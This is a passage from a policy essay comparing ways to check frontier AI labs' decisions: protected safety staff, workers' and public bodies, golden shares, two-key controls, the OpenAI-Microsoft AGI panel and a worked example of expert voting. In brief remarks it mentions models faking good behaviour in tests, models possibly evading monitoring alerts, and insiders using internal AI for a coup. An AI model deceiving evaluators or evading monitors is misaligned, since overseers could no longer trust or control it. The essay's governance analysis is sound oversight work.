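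Internal checks are also weak if the chief executive can dismiss the people who carry them out. Caputo (2024), in *What AI Labs Can Learn From Independent Agencies About Self-Regulation*, gives the example of OpenAI, where directors rely on information from safety groups whose members the chief executive appoints. Caputo would have the board ratify these appointments, protect the staff from removal and set aside money for them that doesn't depend on the company's growth. The proposal is modeled on the US Federal Reserve, whose governors serve staggered 14-year terms. The president can remove them only for cause, and the Fed funds itself with interest on the government securities it owns.

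Caputo's proposal looks stronger after 2026, when OpenAI reportedly folded its Preparedness team into other groups and dismissed three safety researchers. Protection from removal might not have saved their jobs, since mishandling sensitive information could count as good cause. But if the directors had needed to confirm the cause, managers would have had to show them the evidence, and the researchers could have responded to it. The protection also has to cover the team's budget and reporting line, because otherwise management can break up the team without dismissing anyone.

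Caputo acknowledges that American courts have been turning against independent agencies since a 2020 Supreme Court ruling, partly because these agencies limit a president's ability to act. Those cases concern the president's constitutional powers, so they don't prevent a company from protecting its own staff. Caputo thinks labs would still need outside regulation.

### Votes for workers and the public

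Isabelle Ferreras, a sociologist at the University of Louvain, would give power to the whole workforce. In large German companies, workers elect half of the supervisory board, but the shareholders' side chooses the chair, who has the deciding vote. *Ethical and Safe AI Development* (Ferreras, 2025) proposes adding a second chamber for workers alongside the shareholders' board. Each chamber could veto the main strategic decisions, and the two would elect top management together. Ferreras argues that AI changes too quickly for regulators to keep up, while the people who build it learn about problems first.

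The events of November 2023 are awkward for this proposal. Nearly all of OpenAI's employees sided with Altman, so a workers' chamber would almost certainly have blocked his firing. However, the directors would have had to explain their case to the workers' representatives first, and might have persuaded them or learned before acting that they couldn't.

A legal veto would also last longer than the threat of a walkout, because it would not depend on how hard the workers are to replace. But it would need a rule about who counts as a worker, or a shrinking group of well-paid engineers could end up holding the veto.

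The Collective Intelligence Project is a research group that studies public participation in technology. Its paper *Shared Code* acknowledges that employees may lack the information they need and may not act in the public interest when they stand to make a lot of money. It still supports giving them a role, and cites Ginkgo Bioworks, a biotechnology company that gave its employees stock with ten times the normal votes when it listed in 2021. It would also add a stakeholder council, a rotating group of experts and members of the public. The council might hold a seat on the company's board or work under a contract, and its decisions may or may not be binding.

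Members of the public are well placed to say how much risk they will accept in return for better medicines or cheaper software, but they are less able to judge whether a model is faking good behaviour in a test. A council would therefore be more useful for setting the thresholds in a lab's safety framework, perhaps once a year, than for ruling on each model in the weeks before a launch. The Collective Intelligence Project suggests "evaluation juries" of specialists, who would score how serious particular test results are.

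Its strongest proposal is a golden share, a single special share that would let an outside organisation block the company if it violated its mission in specified ways. The holder would not have to run the company or choose its directors. But somebody has to list the violations, and a vague list would invite a lawsuit just when the holder needed to act quickly.

### Two keys for the most powerful systems

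The proposals so far are mainly about releases, but a lab's leaders could also misuse a model they never release. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025), a paper on the models labs use internally, points out that a traditional coup needs many conspirators, any of whom might refuse, while a small group with privileged access to highly advanced AI might manage without them. Governments know little about these models, so the group could also work quickly and in secret.

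Splitting authority is the natural defence. Rosenbacke and colleagues would require "two keys" for irreversible decisions, including whether to run a system that acts faster than people can respond. They would also give every AI agent a named owner, a written purpose, only the permissions it needs for that purpose, and an expiry date. At a lab, this could mean that no single person, including the chief executive, can set thousands of agents to work on hacking, switch off the logs or secretly change a model's instructions.

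Altman's early idea of a safety board as a "second key" only works if the person holding the first key can't dismiss the person holding the second. If one founder controls the lab, the second key-holder would probably have to come from outside it.

Software can enforce a rule like this from day to day by blocking a command until two people have approved it, whereas directors' resolutions need people to enforce them. But an administrator may be able to get around the software, and OpenAI's trouble with its monitoring alerts suggests that the models may be able to as well.

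### The panel that was to verify AGI

In October 2025, OpenAI and Microsoft agreed to let outside experts decide whether OpenAI had reached AGI, a question worth billions of dollars. Since 2019, their partnership had provided that Microsoft would lose some of its rights to OpenAI's technology once AGI was reached. *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026) recounts how the two companies tried to define the term. A 2023 agreement, which The Information later reported, tied AGI to systems that could generate about $100 billion in profits.

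Under the 2025 agreement between Microsoft and OpenAI, an independent expert panel would verify any declaration of AGI by OpenAI (Microsoft, 2025). OpenAI would pay Microsoft a share of its revenue until the panel verified AGI. Microsoft would also keep its rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods until then or through 2030, whichever came first. OpenAI therefore had a reason to declare AGI early and Microsoft to deny it, so both could gain from a neutral judge.

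The panel had no say over whether a model was safe or whether OpenAI could release it. It could not act until OpenAI declared that it had reached AGI. The Decoder's *OpenAI and Microsoft call AGI pointless* noted a week after the announcement that the companies had not disclosed the panel's members or criteria. In February 2026, the companies said that the definition of AGI and the process for determining it had not changed.

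Two months later, OpenAI and Microsoft removed most of the reasons for having a panel. OpenAI (2026) announced on 27 April that its payments to Microsoft would continue through 2030 "independent of OpenAI's technology progress", up to a total cap, and that Microsoft's licence would no longer be exclusive. Willison concluded that the AGI clause was dead, as did Foley (2026) in *Microsoft, OpenAI Amend Their Agreement Again*.

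The April announcement does not mention the panel or the rights to research methods. The companies may therefore never have formally abolished the panel, and those rights could in theory still depend on its verdict. In practice, the panel seems to be finished, and there is no public sign that anyone ever served on it.

The agreement between Microsoft and OpenAI suggests that two companies will accept a binding expert judgement when each fears that the other would otherwise decide in its own favour. Rival labs might accept a shared panel on safety for the same reason. But Microsoft and OpenAI could make their panel irrelevant whenever they both wanted to, and nobody else had a right to object. A safety panel would need a safeguard against this, such as a rule that a regulator or charity must consent before the labs change the panel's role.

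### An invented example: five experts and one model

The benefit of adding experts depends on how they vote and where they get their information. Suppose a lab asks five experts whether to release a model, and each has a 70% chance of objecting if the model is dangerous and a 20% chance if it is safe. These numbers are invented, and real experts' error rates are unknown.

If the experts make their mistakes independently, the results depend heavily on how many objections it takes to block a release.

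| Objections needed to block | Dangerous models blocked | Safe models blocked |
|---|---|---|
| One (every member has a veto) | 99.8% | 67% |
| Two | 97% | 26% |
| Three (majority rule) | 84% | 6% |
| Five (unanimity) | 17% | 0.03% |
| Any of these, if all five err together | 70% | 20% |

The veto figures come from the chance that none of the five experts objects. Each expert misses a dangerous model 30% of the time, so the chance that all five miss it is 0.3 to the fifth power, or about 0.2%, and at least one objects 99.8% of the time. For a safe model, the chance that nobody objects is 0.8 to the fifth power, or about 33%. The majority figures are the sums of the chances of exactly three, four and five objections.

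Majority rule does better than a single expert on both counts. The French mathematician Condorcet worked out in the 18th century that if voters are more often right than wrong, and make their mistakes independently, a majority is right more often than any one of them.

Suppose all five experts read the same briefing from the lab, and it leaves out a worrying test. Either all of them object or none do, so the board performs no better than one person. Adding four more experts with the same briefing would change nothing, whereas nine independent experts using majority rule would block 90% of dangerous models and only 2% of safe ones. If the five experts' errors are shared half the time and independent the other half, majority rule blocks 77% of dangerous models and 13% of safe ones.

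When board members share a briefing, false alarms fall from 67% to 20%, which makes a veto look more reasonable than it is. A lab might praise its board for rarely objecting when the members are all missing the same things. OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee could have this problem because it depends mainly on the company's staff for information. The directors who fired Altman in 2023 also relied heavily on one memo, so their four votes were weaker evidence than four separate inquiries would have been.

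One remedy is to give the experts different evidence. One could study the raw test records, another could interview safety staff, and a third could work with the outside evaluator. Each would then see less of the evidence and might judge less accurately alone. The board can regain most of that accuracy if members write down their verdicts before pooling their evidence. Members also need to avoid using the same AI system to read the records. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) cites an estimate that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google accounted for 88% of businesses' use of language models through programming interfaces, and warns that faults in these services could cause many organisations to fail in the same way.

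Five alignment researchers who trained together probably share some blind spots, so a slightly less expert member with a background in security or accident investigation may add more to the group than a sixth alignment researcher would.

The best voting rule depends on how common dangerous models are and how much harm each kind of mistake does. If ten out of 100 models were dangerous, majority rule would let through one or two of them on average and block about five safe ones. If two objections were enough to block a model, the board would block about 14 more safe models for each additional dangerous one it caught. Going from two objections to one, which gives every member a veto, would block about 130 more safe models for each additional dangerous one. If blocking means six more weeks of testing and the danger is a catastrophe, 14 delays seem worth accepting to catch one more dangerous model.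 Even 130 might be, but a lab facing that many false alarms would soon look for a way to abolish the board.

The example leaves out how members might change their votes because they know the rules. Suppose every member has a veto and one of them has doubts. Her vote only matters if the other four have approved the model, so she may reason that four experts are unlikely to be wrong and drop her objection. If danger and safety were equally likely at the start, four honest approvals and one objection would imply only about a 6% chance that the model is dangerous. The economists Timothy Feddersen and Wolfgang Pesendorfer showed in 1998 that such reasoning can make juries less reliable when their verdicts must be unanimous. But a 6% chance of catastrophe is a very good reason to delay a launch, so the board should agree in advance on how much risk is enough to block a model.

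The numbers also don't account for pressure on the experts. An expert who has been right in private may still give way if the launch is tomorrow and billions of dollars depend on it. The numbers don't cover cases where the lab shows the board only some of its models, or changes a model after the vote, either.

### The proposals against the four tests

A check needs legal power, timely information, independence and someone willing to accept the consequences of using it. None of the proposals clearly has all four.

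| Proposal | Legal power | Information | Independence | Willingness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| External expert board | Binding only if the contract or charter makes it so | Mostly what the lab shares | Good, if members choose their successors and have secure funding | Axon's members resigned in protest |
| Internal audit | None over releases | Very good | Depends on who can dismiss the auditors | Easier, since auditors report and don't block |
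| Protected safety staff | Whatever the directors grant | Very good | Better than now, but they may own shares | Easier if their jobs are safe |
| Workers' chamber | Veto over strategy | Very good | Weak where staff own shares | OpenAI's staff backed the chief executive |
| Public council | Often advisory | Poor without expert help | Strong | Untested at a lab |
| Golden share | Strong, for listed violations | Depends on a right to documents | Strong, if the holder is truly separate | Untested at a lab |
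| Two keys | Strong, if software enforces it | Good for the command at hand | Depends on the second key-holder | Depends on how safe that person's job is |

The people who know most about a model usually depend most on the lab, so it makes more sense to combine these proposals than to choose between them. Protected auditors inside the lab could give evidence directly to an outside board with the right to stop a release, so the board would not have to rely on the chief executive's briefing. A lab could try this without giving workers or the public a vote.

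Rosenbacke and colleagues propose something close to this combination. A team inside the lab would have the same access as employees, money from a fund that all participating labs pay into, and the authority to halt certain actions, including very large training runs and the use of agents outside an isolated test environment. The lab could not dismiss the person with the power to stop these actions. The team would raise concerns first with a named senior employee, then with the board, and then with an independent body that does not yet exist. Each stage would have a time limit. Three of the four people behind the proposal disclose that they also work on tools for reviewing decisions, so they might benefit if labs adopted it.

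### Speed, secrecy, capture and accountability

Caputo concedes that protected safety staff would slow a lab down. A check is meant to cause some delay, but a board can avoid unnecessary delay. Schuett and colleagues warn that a board may be unable to respond to an emergency if it can meet only when the company asks, and that a high quorum (the minimum number of members who must take part) can bias it towards doing nothing. If the board's only power is a veto, doing nothing allows a launch to go ahead.

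A sensible compromise would let any one member pause a release for two weeks, and require a majority to extend the pause. The lab would have to use the two weeks to gather new evidence, because if the same five people vote again with the same information, the board will do no better than under majority rule from the start.

Labs could also agree on the checks before they start training. Rosenbacke and colleagues want each lab to publish how long it takes to build a model and how long independent reviewers need to check it, along with a list of what the reviewers must finish before the next step. Comparing the two times would show whether unanswered questions are accumulating from one model to the next. They would have binding stops take effect only after a set number of labs had signed up, to avoid punishing the first lab to accept them.

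Five experts under confidentiality agreements add little to the risk that a lab's secrets will leak, because the lab already trusts hundreds or thousands of employees with its methods. The experts could read the most sensitive material on the lab's premises. A lab has a better reason to refuse an expert who also advises a rival. Rosenbacke and colleagues suggest that the public should learn that a decision was made, who made it and whether anyone challenged it, while the supervisor keeps the evidence.

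Capture, where overseers come to serve the company they oversee, is harder to prevent. In the voting example, if one of the five experts never objects, majority rule blocks only 65% of dangerous models instead of 84%. With two such members, the figure falls to 34%. A veto rule would still block 97% with two such members, but one member who objects to everything could stop every release. Fixed terms, secure funding and a ban on members taking a job at the lab for some years after their term ends would all help prevent capture.

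An overseer that hasn't been captured can also fail to act. Rosenbacke and colleagues recall that Switzerland's financial regulator had broad powers over Credit Suisse and had worried about the bank for years, but never used the strongest of those powers before the bank collapsed in 2023. They would therefore require a supervisor to record its decisions not to intervene, and have someone review those decisions.

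Group decisions can also make it unclear who is accountable, since the chief executive can blame the board for a bad release. The record of the board's votes should therefore name the executive who remains responsible for the launch even if the experts approve it.

Personal responsibility can also make people too cautious. Rosenbacke and colleagues give the example of surgeons who keep their death rates down by refusing the sickest patients. Similarly, an expert could avoid ever approving a disaster by blocking every model, and the people who would have benefited from those models may never know. Reviews should therefore cover blocked models as well as released ones, and look at what the expert knew and how carefully they weighed it. Schuett and colleagues raise the possibility of another body to oversee the experts. A regulator or a court could do this, which would avoid creating another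 committee that depends on the labs.
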